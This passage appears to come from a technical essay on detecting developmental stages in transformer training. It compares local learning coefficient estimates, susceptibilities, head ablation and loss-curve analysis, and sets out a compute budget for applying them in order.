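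Ji and colleagues provide the most direct test for individual components. They used interventions to identify a circuit in the billion-weight Pythia model that matches closing brackets to opening ones, then asked whether changes in local geometry accompany changes in the effect of removing a component. The median partial rank correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.51, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in order. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by all the components. A count of the constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it did not follow the growth of a component already in the circuit.

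With a correlation of 0.51, the geometry of a single head is useful for choosing which heads to examine, but it is too weak a guide to timing to replace examining them. The test used the Fisher trace, which depends only on curvature, so it does not show whether a full LLC or a susceptibility would do better or worse.

A fair comparison of the methods would need changes whose timing is known in advance. Researchers could add or remove one kind of text in the training data at a fixed step, and repeat this at different steps in many small models. They could then give each method the same computing budget, count its correct detections and false alarms, and measure its delays. Abrupt changes in the data would probably be easier to detect than ordinary stages, so the results would be closer to an upper limit on each method's performance.

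### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a team has trained one of Carroll and colleagues' transformers and can use as much compute for the analysis as for training. At the published settings, four LLC estimates would use 85% of that compute. The plan below uses a shorter sampling run, with eight chains of 1,500 steps and batches of 256, so each set of samples takes 2% of the training compute. A stronger pull towards the checkpoint lets short chains settle sooner, but it also makes the estimate depend more on steepness.

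| Step | Work | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outputs on two sets of 512 sequences at all 2,203 checkpoints | 0.5% |
| 2 | The outputs on one set again, with each of the 8 heads switched off in turn | 2% |
| 3 | Ten trial runs to tune the sampler | 20% |
| 4 | LLC estimates at 12 checkpoints | 24% |
| 5 | Seven of these again with a different pull | 14% |
| 6 | Susceptibilities of 8 heads to 4 probe datasets at 2 checkpoints | 39% |

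The first step gives loss curves, which the team can split any way it likes, and a trajectory to compare with simulated random walks. One of the two input sets should be unlike the training data, because the loss on new tasks confirmed the turns away from ridge. The team picks perhaps three candidate boundaries from these results.

Switching off heads is usually part of circuit analysis, which comes last, but there is little reason to delay the simplest version, because running it at every checkpoint takes only as much compute as one short LLC estimate. It shows when the outputs begin to depend on each head. However, it can miss a function that several heads share, because the others may compensate when one is switched off, and in Baker and colleagues' tests its results had almost no correlation with susceptibilities. The later steps are therefore still worth running.

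Nine of the 12 LLC estimates would go around the candidates, one at each turning point and one some distance to either side. A turning point in a PC score can mark the middle of a change, in which case three estimates close together would all fall partway through it. The remaining three estimates should go where nothing seems to happen. If the LLC changes as much there as it does at the candidates, the turning points were a poor guide to where it changes. The repeats with a different pull help to separate real changes in complexity from the effect of a shrinking gradient.

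The team would measure susceptibilities at one checkpoint on each side of the best-supported boundary. Each checkpoint needs nine sets of samples, so the two together take more compute than all 12 LLC estimates. Comparing the two response matrices should suggest which heads changed and on which data. The probes should include some text or tasks that the first step did not single out, because otherwise the measurement can only confirm what the team already suspects.

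The remaining step is circuit analysis of a few heads over one short stretch of training, which takes little compute but a lot of researchers' time. They would trace what the heads read and write, switch them off in groups, and ideally retrain without the data suspected of causing the change to see whether it still happens.

The steps go in the same order for a large language model, but the susceptibility step has to be smaller. At Baker and colleagues' price for a model with 1.4 billion weights, measuring all 384 heads at two checkpoints would cost $10,000, and measuring 40 heads would cost about a tenth of that. Some of those 40 should be chosen at random, rather than all by the effect of switching them off, because that effect agrees so little with susceptibility.

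This order depends heavily on its first step. The published results for Hoogland and colleagues' two models give a rough idea of what it would miss. The LLC curves have eight stage boundaries, and only five have a form nearby, even counting the loosest matches. A team that made its LLC estimates around the forms would have had no reason to look near step 900 of the language model or near step 320,000 of the regression model.

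The plan is worst at detecting changes inside the network that do not affect its outputs. For example, because the search starts from outputs, it would probably detect the induction circuit only once the circuit improved the predictions, and miss the earlier signalling between its heads. No step of the plan would detect a skill that the chosen inputs never require, or a structure that forms and disappears between two saved checkpoints.
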